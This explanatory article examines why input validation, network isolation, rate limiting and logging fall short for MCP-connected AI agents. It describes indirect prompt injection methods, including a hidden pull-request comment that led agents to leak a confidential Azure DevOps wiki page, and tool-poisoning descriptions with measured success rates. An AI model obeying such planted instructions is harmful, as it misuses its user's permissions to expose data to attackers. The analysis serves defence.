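# The limits of input validation, network isolation, rate limiting and logging for AI agents that connect many services

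## AI agents, tool servers and the four controls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. When a customer asks about a late delivery, an agent can look up the order in a database, write to the courier and close the support ticket, whereas a chatbot can only reply. To do this, the agent needs access to all three services, and it reads what other people have written in them. An attacker with no access to the database can therefore write to the support address, and the agent may treat part of the message as an instruction and act on it in the database.

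Organisations use four standard controls to protect software that exchanges data with other software. Input validation checks that a message has the permitted form before a program processes it. Network isolation restricts which machines or network segments may connect to each other. Rate limiting caps how many requests a caller may make in a given period. Logging produces an audit log of who did what, when, and through which service. All four predate AI agents and came into use with programs whose behaviour a developer had fixed in advance. An agent's behaviour depends partly on the text it reads, which raises the question of how well these controls protect an organisation that runs agents.

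### Hosts, clients and servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI application find and call tools on many servers. Before MCP, each pairing of agent and tool could need its own connector. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, OpenAI began to support it in March 2025, and Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026; the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. The project's latest release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main developer kits. Downloads overstate use, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but MCP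 is clearly no longer a niche standard.

The host is the application the user works in, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. It coordinates the language model, keeps the full conversation and permits or refuses connections. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools and data from one service. A company might run one server for its database and another for its email. The host contains clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server.

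Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The email server never needs to contact the database server. But the host combines results from all its clients into the text that the model reads, so text from one service can affect what the agent does in another, even with no connection between the two servers.

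The person who connects an agent to several services is often not an engineer. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two issue trackers, email and the customer support system for everyday work. Traditionally, a developer would study the interfaces, review their security and write the connector by hand. With MCP, the user adds the servers and the agent works out how to use data from one system in another.

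### One tool call, from question to answer

Suppose that a user asks an assistant about the weather in New York. The client has already requested the weather server's list of tools, and the server has returned one named `get_weather`. With the name come a description in plain English and an input schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. Here the schema requires one piece of text, a city name or zip code. The model reads the description along with the user's question and picks the tool. The client then sends the server this message, adapted from an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

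```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "arguments": { "location": "New York" },
    "name": "get_weather"
  },
  "id": 7
}
```

This is a tool call, a structured request the agent sends to make a service read or change something. The first line inside the braces identifies the message format, and the `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The rest names the tool and its argument. A real request also carries metadata about the protocol version and the client. The server checks the argument against the schema, looks up the weather and returns a result with the same `id`. The result contains a few lines of text that give the temperature as 72°F and the sky as partly cloudy. The host adds that text to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer or, in a longer task, makes another call.

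An agent can continue a task after a failed check. If an agent booking travel supplies a departure date in the past, the server returns a plain-language error message, and the client should pass it to the model so that the model can correct the date and try again. This loop makes the agent useful, but it also means that the agent reacts to whatever text comes back. A result can carry optional annotations for its intended audience, its priority and when it was last changed, but none of these indicates whether the model may act on the text as an instruction. The specification recommends, without requiring it, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

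The example follows revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol, which the protocol's versioning page lists as current. Each revision is named after the date of the last change that broke compatibility with older software. According to the project's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers aim to publish the next release on 30 March 2027, after dropping an earlier target of December 2026.

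### Injected instructions and confused deputies

The weather report is harmless because nobody hostile wrote it. An agent at work also reads a good deal of untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or operator can write. Indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in untrusted content so that the agent carries it out. The attacker never addresses the agent directly and only has to write somewhere the agent will later fetch text from. Errico and colleagues list support tickets, emails, calendar events, issue trackers, pull requests (proposed changes to code) and shared documents as such places. A hidden comment in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, can also carry the instruction.

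In the main illustration, a customer opens a ticket with a company whose support is handled by an AI agent. The ticket looks like a request for help with a fault, but it tells the agent to gather logs from every data warehouse it can reach and upload them to an outside address. The customer can't query a data warehouse, but the agent can, and it may treat the request as part of its job. This resembles SQL injection, where text typed into a form reaches a database as a command, though the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has cautioned against treating the two as the same.

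The harm in that example comes from the agent's own permissions, which is why writers on the subject call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. The same thing can happen to a caretaker in a block of flats who holds a key to every door and takes requests from a box in the hall. A stranger drops in a note, apparently from a tenant, asking him to unlock flat 12 at noon for a plumber, and he does. Every lock worked and the caretaker was entitled to open the door, but he used his key for someone who had no right to it.

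The damage an injection can do depends on the agent's tools, and an agent often has many. Errico and colleagues count over 90 on the official MCP server of GitHub, the code-hosting service, including some that delete files and others that read pull requests. They also report that most hosts give users no easy way to limit an agent to a safe subset. Reviewing the code won't reliably reveal the danger either. In *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), Yang, Zheng and colleagues, who build testing tools at the Chinese technology company Tencent, list hidden instructions and actions beyond the caller's authority among the weaknesses that appear only when somebody interacts with a running agent.

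### What each control inspects

Each of the four controls applies to only part of a task, and catches an attack only if the attack is visible in that part.

| Control | Unit it inspects | Question it answers | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | A message | Does this message have the permitted form? | A harmful message differs in form from a harmless one |
| Network isolation | A connection | May these two machines connect? | Data and commands cannot pass between machines that have no permitted connection |
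| Rate limiting | A count of requests | Has this caller made too many requests in this period? | Abuse needs more requests than ordinary use |
| Logging | A record | Who did what, when, and through which service? | The record of an attack differs from the record of ordinary work |

Input validation guarantees more when the permitted form is narrower. One sample tool in Model Context Protocol's specification adds two numbers, and its schema gives an attacker very little opportunity to misuse it. Another, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a database query, both as plain text, so a schema check confirms only that the query is text. Errico and colleagues would replace such a tool with one that accepts only a month and a year and then runs a revenue query that the company's data team has already reviewed. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends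 a broader form of validation, in which developers check the schema and also whether values fall in the expected range and suit the context in which the tool will use them.

Network isolation restricts which systems a machine can reach. A machine with no route to the payroll database cannot query it, whatever its messages contain. Operators commonly add an egress allowlist, which lists the only outside destinations a system may contact. Errico and colleagues recommend running every MCP server in a container, a sealed-off environment on a machine, with network access only to approved endpoints. The NSA recommends filtering outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows specified addresses and access methods.

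A rate limit caps volume, so the operator has to decide what to count. For agents, Errico and colleagues suggest limits per user and per tool on the number of calls, the amount of text processed and cost. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes calls easier to count by requiring requests over HTTP to carry the tool's name in a header. The protocol's maintainers point out that a rate limiter can then meter calls without opening the body of each message.

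Logging helps an organisation notice an attack or reconstruct one it missed but, unlike the other three controls, it doesn't block anything. Errico and colleagues recommend that each entry record the user's identity, the time, the session, the original prompt, the tool and its parameters, the server's identity and the full response. Even with all these details, a malicious export of customer records could look like an analyst's routine weekly export.

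The protocol's rules already cover much of this. They require servers to validate all tool inputs and limit the rate of calls, and they recommend that clients log tool use. In practice, the NSA finds that many MCP implementations keep no log at all or record only minimal metadata. Errico and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication enabled. These failures are serious, but installing the missing control is a familiar remedy. Attacks that succeed even when every control is in place and working are a harder problem.

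### The claim that the four fall short

In section 1.3.3 of their November 2025 paper, Errico and colleagues assert that traditional security mechanisms are insufficient for MCP deployments because agents are dynamic programs. A reviewer can read ordinary source code before release and work out the paths that data may take through it, but nobody can list in advance the exact sequence of tools an agent will call, because the model picks each step based on what the previous one returned. Users want this flexibility because an agent that meets an error should try another approach.

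The paper describes limits to each of the four controls. Input validation prevents some injection attacks but cannot protect against syntactically valid input that contains malicious instructions for the model. Network isolation gives limited protection when an agent can communicate with several MCP servers, because the agent bridges the network boundaries. Rate limiting may fail when a single request triggers a large cascade of actions across services. Logging may not detect attacks that resemble legitimate use.

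These claims differ in strength. Only the one about input validation uses an unqualified "cannot", and whether it is true depends on what counts as validation, since some filters are designed to assess a text's meaning as well as its form. The claims about rate limiting and logging use "may", so one well-documented case would be enough to confirm each. Someone running an agent would have far more use for knowing how often such failures happen and under what conditions, but the passage gives no figures.

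The paper has little support for its four-part claim, which takes up a few sentences and cites only an August 2025 YouTube video by a channel called Byte Theories. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors describe a demonstration in which they built an MCP server with two tools, one that returned software documentation and one that accepted feedback. They programmed the feedback tool to reply to any feedback by asking the agent for configuration details from the user's environment. They report that multiple commercial agents complied, but they don't name the products or give the number of trials. The result suggests that text returned by a tool can steer an agent, but the demonstration didn't test any of the four controls. The authors also work for vendors (Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace), which is another reason to look for evidence from other sources.

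Later in the same paper, Errico and colleagues still recommend filters on what enters and leaves MCP servers, sandboxes with a network allowlist, rate limits and detailed logs. In their table of threats, they credit rate limiting with preventing the bulk theft of data. But they hold that no single control fully mitigates any threat, and they propose several layers, enforced at a gateway, a component that all tool calls pass through and that can allow, change or refuse them. In that context, the claim is that each control can work exactly as designed and still leave a gap through which an agent carries an attack, not that the controls are useless.

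The NSA came to a similar judgement in May 2026, without citing the earlier paper. It said that traditional principles, including authentication, authorization and input validation, remain necessary wherever an organisation deploys MCP, but that agentic systems introduce risks that established defences do not adequately address. These include agents calling new tools at run time, agents accepting one another's output without verifying it, and context leaking or blending from one task into the next. The agency recommends parameter validation, an outgoing proxy, rate limits and logs of every tool invocation, among other measures, but does not single out the same four controls as the paper. It bases its argument on published vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations, and does not measure how often attacks get past a given control.

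Both documents cover older revisions of the protocol, the 2025-06-18 revision for Errico and colleagues and the 2025-11-25 revision for the NSA. Some of their detail is therefore out of date, particularly on sessions and authorization, which the maintainers reworked in July 2026. The announced changes also cover routing and caching, but none of them separates instructions from data in the text a model reads.

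## A hidden comment in Azure DevOps as a worked case

In July 2026, Manifold Security, a company that sells security for running agents, demonstrated an indirect prompt injection against Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps. A comment hidden in a pull request made a reviewer's agent copy a confidential page to where the attacker could read it. As of 21 July, The Hacker News, a security news site, knew of no public report of the technique being used outside Manifold's testing. The case matters because the agent had permission for every call it made.

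Azure DevOps divides an organisation's work into projects. A project can hold code, a wiki, work items such as tasks and bug reports, and pipelines, which are automated jobs that build, test or release software. An employee may have access to one project but not another. The MCP server gives an agent tools for all of these and acts with the user's permissions.

Microsoft offers a local version of the server, which runs on the user's side, and a hosted version, which Microsoft runs itself. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps local MCP Server is generally available* (2025) describes the local version as sitting between the AI assistant and the organisation's Azure DevOps. Manifold tested a local build of version 2.7.0, which logs in with a personal access token, a credential that lets a program act on a user's behalf.

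### From the pull request to the confidential page

The demonstration involves two projects, referred to here as Website and Payroll. The attacker contributes to Website but has no rights in Payroll. The reviewer can open both.

The attacker opens an ordinary-looking pull request in the Website project and hides instructions in its description. The reviewer asks an agent to review the change. The agent fetches the description through the MCP server and follows the hidden instructions instead of the reviewer's request. It starts a pipeline in the Payroll project, reads a confidential wiki page there and posts the page as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker reads it.

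Azure DevOps correctly grants the agent's requests because they carry the reviewer's valid token, so the attacker never logs in to Payroll or steals a password. The agent is a confused deputy, like the caretaker who unlocked flat 12. According to Manifold, the same access extends to source code, work items and secrets (the passwords and keys that programs use). The published accounts don't explain what the pipeline run contributed to the theft, but the run shows that the hidden text could make the agent start work in another project as well as read from it.

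Manifold got the same result with two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, so the problem doesn't come from one vendor's model or host. But neither The Hacker News nor Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports how many attempts Manifold made or how many failed. The demonstration shows that the whole chain can work, but not how often it would. Manifold also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its claim about the server's code is better supported than its claim about the agents, because The Hacker News checked the code independently.

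### What the reviewer saw and what the agent received

Pull request descriptions in Azure DevOps accept Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Markdown allows HTML comments, which are notes that browsers don't display, so a reviewer who opens the description in a browser doesn't see them. Software that requests the same description gets the text exactly as the author typed it, including any comments, and the MCP server passes all of it to the agent.

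The reviewer and the agent thus read different versions of the same description. Hiding the instruction served only to deceive the reviewer. A model can read a visible instruction just as well and might still follow it, but the reviewer might notice it first.

Microsoft (2026) described the same trick on GitHub, where an outside actor opened an issue with an injection inside an HTML comment, invisible in the browser but visible to the model. In another example from the same article, Microsoft believed the actor was using a copy of an open-source project to test which injections worked before disclosing or exploiting them. People other than Manifold have evidently tried hidden comments, but these examples point to testing on GitHub, not theft through Azure DevOps.

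### Why Microsoft's safeguard did not apply

Microsoft's server already had a defence against injected instructions. The technique, which Microsoft calls spotlighting, wraps untrusted content in markers so that the model can tell data from the instructions it should follow. A shared function does the wrapping, and the tools that return wiki pages and build logs send their output through it. The tool that fetches pull requests, `repo_get_pull_request_by_id`, did not, so the pull request description reached the agent unmarked.

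The gap mattered because a pull request often carries text from someone with fewer rights to someone with more. Manifold regards this as the normal case, since reviewers are often senior to the people whose work they review. Microsoft had covered the tool that returned the Payroll wiki page, so the design marked the confidential page as data but not the attacker's instructions. Marking the page could not have protected it, because the markers are meant to stop a model from obeying text, not from copying it.

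Sending the pull request tool's output through the existing function would be a small job, but it might not have stopped the attack. Both news accounts caution that marking makes injection harder without ruling it out. A more general weakness is that Microsoft applied the marking one tool at a time. Developers must remember to add it to every new tool that returns other people's text, and users are unlikely to notice an omission. It would be safer for the server to mark all results unless a developer exempted a tool, because the output of a forgotten tool would still be marked.

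### Microsoft's response

Manifold reported the behaviour to Microsoft before publishing. Underhill writes that Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Hacker News that the behaviour was "a known class of AI risk" and that the report would inform the company's continuing work on safeguards. The spokesperson didn't say whether Microsoft would change the code or assign a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

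Microsoft also pointed out that the attacker needs write access to a project and that a second person has to run an AI tool on the content. It advised customers to limit access to projects and to "review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them." The first recommendation is sound, but the second fails against this attack if the reviewer checks in the browser, where the comment is invisible. Searching the raw descriptions for HTML comments would find it, and The Hacker News suggests doing this for open pull requests.

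On 21 July no release had fixed the flaw, and the newest version, 2.8.0, dated from 24 June. The Hacker News found the gap still present in the current source code and no CVE in the public databases. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) announced the hosted version and said the company had recently consolidated the local server's tools to match it. It mentions neither the flaw nor a fix, so it doesn't show whether the reworked tools mark pull request descriptions.

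Manifold did not test the hosted server. It told The Hacker News that the cause lies in the server's code, not in how the agent connects to it. That would suggest the hosted version had the same gap, but Microsoft has not addressed this. Many users could not have moved to the hosted version anyway. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Cursor and several other clients could not yet log in to it through Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and had to stay on the local server. Copilot CLI could connect to either server.

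### Four conditions the attack needed

The demonstration worked because four conditions held at the same time. Manifold did not remove them one at a time, so the effects described here are inferences from the reported sequence.

1. The attacker could write text in a pull request. Tighter access to Website would keep strangers out, but a contributor has an ordinary reason to be there, and so does anyone who takes over a contributor's account. If the server had stripped HTML comments from descriptions, this particular text would never have reached the agent. The attacker could then have tried visible text, with a greater risk of discovery.

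2. A workflow passed that text to an agent. Had the reviewer read the pull request unaided, the hidden comment would have done nothing. An organisation could also let the agent see only the proposed code and not the description, but the attacker wrote the code too and could place instructions in it.

3. The reviewer had wider access than the attacker. If the reviewer's token had covered Website alone, Azure DevOps would have refused both the pipeline run and the wiki read. The agent might still have followed the hidden text, but it could have misused only what was in Website, much of which the attacker could probably see already.

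4. The agent could run tools without asking. Manifold tested with automatic approval and no prompt for each call. With prompts switched on, the reviewer would have had a chance to ask why a review of Website needed a pipeline in Payroll, provided that they read the prompt before accepting it.

Narrowing the token looks like the most dependable of these changes, because it limits the damage even when the model is fooled and nobody notices. It also goes against a common view of what makes an agent safe. Farhan Shahnewaz, a Microsoft engineer whose walkthrough InfoQ quotes, says one advantage of the hosted server is that the assistant inherits exactly the developer's permissions. This prevents developers from using an agent to reach things they couldn't otherwise open, but in Manifold's demonstration the attacker needed only the reviewer's permissions. Reviewing Website doesn't require access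 to Payroll, even if the reviewer has good reasons to use Payroll at other times.

Automation would make the second and fourth conditions easier to meet. Manifold notes that teams are moving towards reviews and summaries that start on a trigger, with no person launching each run or reading each result. The hidden text would then take effect without anyone starting a run, and a leak could go on longer before anyone noticed. Microsoft also released its own AI reviewer for the platform, Copilot Code Review for Azure Repos, in public preview in late August 2026, according to its *Azure DevOps Blog*. Manifold's July tests did not cover that product.

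The attacker also needed a way to get the page back, which the four conditions leave out. The developer and writer Simon Willison includes this in what he calls the lethal trifecta: an agent's access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and means of sending data out. Here the agent could send data out through the tool for posting comments. The Hacker News recommends keeping that tool, along with pipeline runs and wiki reads, away from an agent that only reviews code. The local server already lets users load tools in groups, called domains, which Microsoft introduced to keep the number of active tools under clients' limits. Reviewers should lose little by leaving out wikis and pipelines, but without the comment tool they would have to copy the agent's findings into the pull request by hand.

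### What the four controls would have seen

Manifold did not test input validation, network isolation, rate limiting or logging, and neither news account states which of them, if any, were in place. The analysis below is inferred from the sequence of calls and assumes that an organisation had installed all four controls and that they worked as designed.

Input validation at the MCP server would have checked the arguments of each call. The agent asked for an existing pull request, pipeline and wiki page, then submitted text for a comment. Nothing in the reported sequence suggests that any of these requests was malformed. The instructions arrived in a tool's result, which input validation doesn't examine. Azure DevOps could have stopped the demonstration as Manifold built it by refusing descriptions that contain HTML comments, but that rule would also reject harmless comments, and it wouldn't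 catch an instruction written in visible text.

Network isolation couldn't have blocked the connections used in this attack without also blocking the review. The agent read the description, the wiki page and the pipeline from Azure DevOps and wrote the comment back there, so its egress allowlist has to include that service. Permissions inside Azure DevOps separate the Website and Payroll projects, and a firewall outside the service can't enforce them. The hosted server's address identifies the organisation but not the project, so a rule based on the address alone would treat both projects alike. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department, notes that the server doesn't change where an organisation's data is stored. The stolen page also stayed within Azure DevOps, but it still reached someone with no right to read it.

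Rate limiting would have done little to stop the attack, because the reported chain has only four steps: fetch the pull request, run the pipeline, read the wiki page and post the comment. Real runs may have involved a few more calls, but a legitimate review that opens several files could easily make as many. A cap low enough to interrupt the theft would therefore also interrupt ordinary work. An administrator could set the limit on pipeline runs to zero during reviews, but that would work by banning a particular tool, not by limiting how often the agent makes calls.

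Logging would have helped most, though only after the page had leaked. Because the agent used the reviewer's token, a log in Azure DevOps would presumably attribute every action to the reviewer, who was allowed to take each one. Manifold's researchers said the problem lay in "the sequence and intent, driven by text that a human never saw." A log that lists actions separately, without linking them to the task that caused them, would not show that sequence. The agent's tool trace is more useful because it shows that the pipeline run and the wiki read happened during a review of Website. The Hacker News advises organisations to search those traces for cross-project pipeline runs, wiki reads and comments that the agent posted during a review.

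If the log also kept the full response to each call, as Errico and colleagues recommend, an investigator could recover the hidden comment that had redirected the agent. There was also evidence outside any log, because the agent had posted the confidential page under the pull request, where the reviewer could see it too.

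## Why a valid input can carry a malicious instruction

The pull request description in Manifold's demonstration was valid text. Azure DevOps accepts Markdown in that field, Markdown allows hidden comments, and the attacker broke neither rule. Errico and colleagues claim more generally that input validation cannot protect an agent against well-formed input that contains malicious instructions, but they don't spell out why. The argument needs four premises:

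1. A validator decides whether a string belongs to a permitted set.
2. A free-text field has to permit ordinary language.
3. Ordinary language includes instructions.
4. A language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data.

If all four premises hold, a message can pass every check and still redirect the agent that reads it. The argument does not establish how often this happens. It also does not apply to fields where a developer can do without free text, because premise 2 is false there.

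### A support ticket that passes its schema

Suppose that a company's support system accepts tickets with a numeric id and a body of up to 2,000 characters. The schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "ticket_id": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "body": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 2000 }
  },
  "required": ["ticket_id", "body"],
  "additionalProperties": false
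}
```

A validator using this schema rejects a ticket if its id contains a letter, its body runs to 2,001 characters or it includes an extra field. Suppose two tickets describe the same broken export button. One asks for help with it. The other also asks the agent to collect logs from the company's data warehouses and upload them to an outside address, as in Errico and colleagues' illustration. Each has a whole-number id and a body of permitted length, so both pass. The validator has worked correctly, because the schema doesn't limit what a body may ask for.

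If the company rejected every ticket that contains an instruction, it would also reject ordinary customer requests for refunds, changes of address and copies of invoices. Whether the agent should act on a request depends on who made it and what that person is entitled to. An identically worded request to export the customer list may be routine from the sales manager and an attack from a stranger. A validator that checks only the text has to accept both requests or reject both.

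The NSA recommends validating more than the text. Its example is a mathematics tool with an extra "context" parameter, which an attacker could manipulate to make the tool read or write files even though the sum and the answer both look valid. The agency also advises developers to block or restrict the forwarding of data if its source is unclear or may be a user. This is sensible, but it relies on knowing where the data came from, which the ticket's schema doesn't record.

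### Why parameterised queries have no counterpart

Developers have largely solved a similar problem with databases. SQL injection works because a vulnerable website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a query in SQL, the language the database runs.

A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command separate from the value. The developer writes the command with a placeholder, such as `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out the command's structure from that text alone. The program supplies the name separately, so if a visitor types an SQL command into the search box, the database searches for a customer whose name matches that text instead of running it.

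This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The name field can remain free text because the database never treats its contents as a command. Free text causes an injection problem only if the program that reads it can interpret it as an instruction.

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the token most likely to come next. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) argues that this process does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. In its example, a recruiter asks a model to score a candidate's CV. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV asking for approval, the model may treat that sentence as part of the recruiter's request. No placeholder in the prompt can guarantee that the model treats the CV only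 as data to be scored.

Developers can put markers around the CV or train a model to give less weight to instructions inside it. David C regards these techniques as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He is also wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

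Some recent models ignore nearly all the injected instructions in published tests. This improvement doesn't make premise 4 out of date, because the premise refers to an enforced boundary. A parameterised query treats every value as data, including values that nobody has tested. A model only tends to resist injected instructions, so researchers have to measure how often it does, and a good score on known attacks doesn't guarantee the same result on new ones.

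*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several US universities and elsewhere, extends the comparison to computer processors. A processor can mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. According to the paper, language models have no equivalent separation and process trusted and untrusted text together.

It also points out that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds during a task. Someone who asks an agent to install a program may expect it to find the installation guide and follow it. So even if an agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, it would still have to decide which instructions to follow. Databases don't have this problem because their users never want data, such as a customer's name, to run as a command.

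Parameterised queries remain useful on the MCP server, where they stop a value an agent supplies from altering a fixed query, but they don't prevent the agent from choosing the wrong query. If a tool lets the agent write the whole SQL command, a malicious ticket can lead the agent to write a harmful one, and the database will run it as an ordinary command.

### What narrow types can guarantee

The best objection is that many fields don't need free text. For example, Errico and colleagues' fixed revenue query, `get_revenue_for_month`, accepts only a month and a year, whereas the `execute_sql` tool on the official MCP server for Snowflake, a data warehouse, accepts any SQL query.

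If the revenue tool accepts years from a ten-year range, it has 12 months × 10 years = 120 possible inputs. Choosing one of them conveys log₂ 120, or about 7 bits, which is roughly as much as a single typed character and too little for an upload address, let alone a task. A 2,000-character body that can use any of the 95 printable keyboard characters can convey up to 2,000 × log₂ 95, or roughly 13,000 bits. English prose is fairly predictable and conveys much less than this maximum, but 2,000 characters are still more than enough for detailed instructions.

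The narrow tool also limits the damage after an attack has begun. If an agent follows instructions in a malicious ticket, `get_revenue_for_month` lets it obtain only one of 120 approved monthly figures per call, whereas `execute_sql` lets it request anything its database account may read. This limit holds no matter how thoroughly the ticket has misled the model, so it is much more reliable than the model's resistance to injection.

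Even a field that accepts only a few values can be dangerous. A field that confirms whether to delete an account has only two, and "yes" could do serious harm. The developer has to consider what would happen if an attacker chose the worst permitted value.

Restricting a tool's input doesn't restrict its output. A tool for reading tickets may accept only a numeric ID and still return 2,000 characters written by a stranger. To keep free text away from the model, the output would also have to be restricted, for example to a revenue figure or a category from a fixed list.

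The main drawback is that somebody has to anticipate each use. An analyst who wants revenue by region can't get it from the monthly tool and has to wait for another one. Errico and colleagues acknowledge that organisations would need to maintain and deploy their own MCP servers for this purpose. A large collection of narrow tools also takes up space in the model's input. They report that the 90-odd tools on GitHub's official server use more than 46,000 tokens, or about 500 each.

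Despite this cost, approved queries have the benefit of giving consistent results. An agent that writes its own SQL may produce a different query each time someone asks the same question, and some of those queries may be wrong. For routine reports, the narrow tool therefore seems preferable even without the security argument. Emails, fault reports and code reviews are harder to restrict because their value lies in details that nobody listed in advance. Outsiders can also often write them.

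### Conventional flaws that validation still stops

Validation remains essential against attacks on the server's own code. In command injection, a server builds a system command from an argument, and part of the argument runs as an additional command. In path traversal, a file path leads outside the folder the server should be confined to. Operating systems have exact rules for commands and paths, so a developer can prevent both attacks by checking values against those rules or by not passing them to a command interpreter.

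These flaws are common among the publicly reported vulnerabilities in MCP software. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE catalogue for disclosures up to February 2026 and kept 24 after removing unrelated uses of "MCP". Seven were command injection, five were path traversal and four were other ways to run code remotely. The paper attributed 18 of the 24 to insufficient input validation.

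Three of the flaws were in Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. In one, the server passed some arguments to Git's command line without sanitising them. In another, it failed to check properly that a requested repository was within the permitted location. Anthropic fixed these two in version 2025.12.17 by sanitising the arguments and checking the repository path before use, neither of which required a better language model.

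The CVE catalogue misses some known flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 35 relevant vulnerabilities in CVE entries and 18 more in reports on the projects' GitHub pages, for a total of 53 across 45 servers.

Studies that look for new flaws give very different impressions of how common those flaws are. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) used automated code analysis on 222 open-source Python repositories and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 of them, or 86%. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, fewer than three per thousand repositories.

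The gap comes largely from what the studies counted. Kumar and colleagues counted weaknesses in the code without showing that an attacker could exploit each one, so their count probably includes many harmless findings. Sun and colleagues looked for three kinds of flaw and reported only those they could trigger through a working agent, so their count misses other kinds of flaw and any that their tool failed to trigger. Neither study measured the share of servers that an attacker could break into.

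In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 servers on the public internet for *Exposed by Design* (2026) and reported 68 vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses. Some of the evidence was indirect. For example, Padilla inferred that one server had tried to contact an internal cloud service because it took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3.

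An attacker can also combine prompt injection with a conventional software flaw. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can influence only the text an agent processes. In Bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer, they found a tool that inserted a file path into a system command that ran with administrator rights. The schema required the path to be text, so a malicious path passed validation. The attacker's text could therefore lead the agent to make a valid tool call that took control of the container running the software.

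A stricter check inside that tool would have stopped the takeover, although the agent might still have written an unwanted file. Validation works best close to the operation it protects, where the developer knows whether the text will become a path, a command or a web address. A general check at the edge of the system has to accept or reject the text without that information.

### Instructions in tool descriptions and results

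Like tickets and emails, text from a malicious server can redirect an agent. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where such a server can insert instructions: a tool's description, the explanations of its arguments and the result of a call. All three reach the model as text, just as a user's request does.

The input schema gives little protection here because it limits what the agent may send to the tool, not what the server may write in the tool's description. One framework in their study, Pydantic AI, checks that a schema has the correct structure but accepts any text as a description. Errico and colleagues add that many hosts don't show descriptions to users by default.

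Security researchers call an attack through a tool's description "tool poisoning". The NSA describes a demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool description led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The attack worked without giving the malicious server access to WhatsApp, because the agent already had it. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use, so checking the description only at installation wouldn't have revealed the attack.

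*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such descriptions work, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and 1,348 test cases. Each test case combined an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. The poisoned tool never ran, and a test counted as successful for the attacker only if the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action.

Across 20 model configurations, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The model that refused most often did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks usually failed because the model ignored the poisoned description, not because it detected the danger.

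The most effective type of attack, with an average success rate of 46.7%, changed a detail in an action the user had requested. A description might cause the agent to send an email to the attacker instead of the intended recipient. This is particularly hard for input validation to catch, because the attacker's address has the same form as a colleague's.

Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions that an older test had placed in tool results and put them in tool descriptions instead. The attacks' success rate fell to almost zero on the model they tried. They suggest that a result has more influence because it is the newest text in the model's input, while a description is one of many. An attack written for one may therefore not work in the other, even though both reach the model by the same route.

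*MCPTox* tested models that are now old, and it recorded the tool calls they chose without carrying them out. Shaikh and Montaruli addressed both limitations in July 2026. They tested 18 models with 11 agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) and with OpenAI's programming interface alone. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each combination, with working tools and a planted secret for the attacker to steal.

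The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The average is lower than in *MCPTox*, but the two studies used different models, scenarios and definitions of success, so the difference doesn't show that tool poisoning has become less effective.

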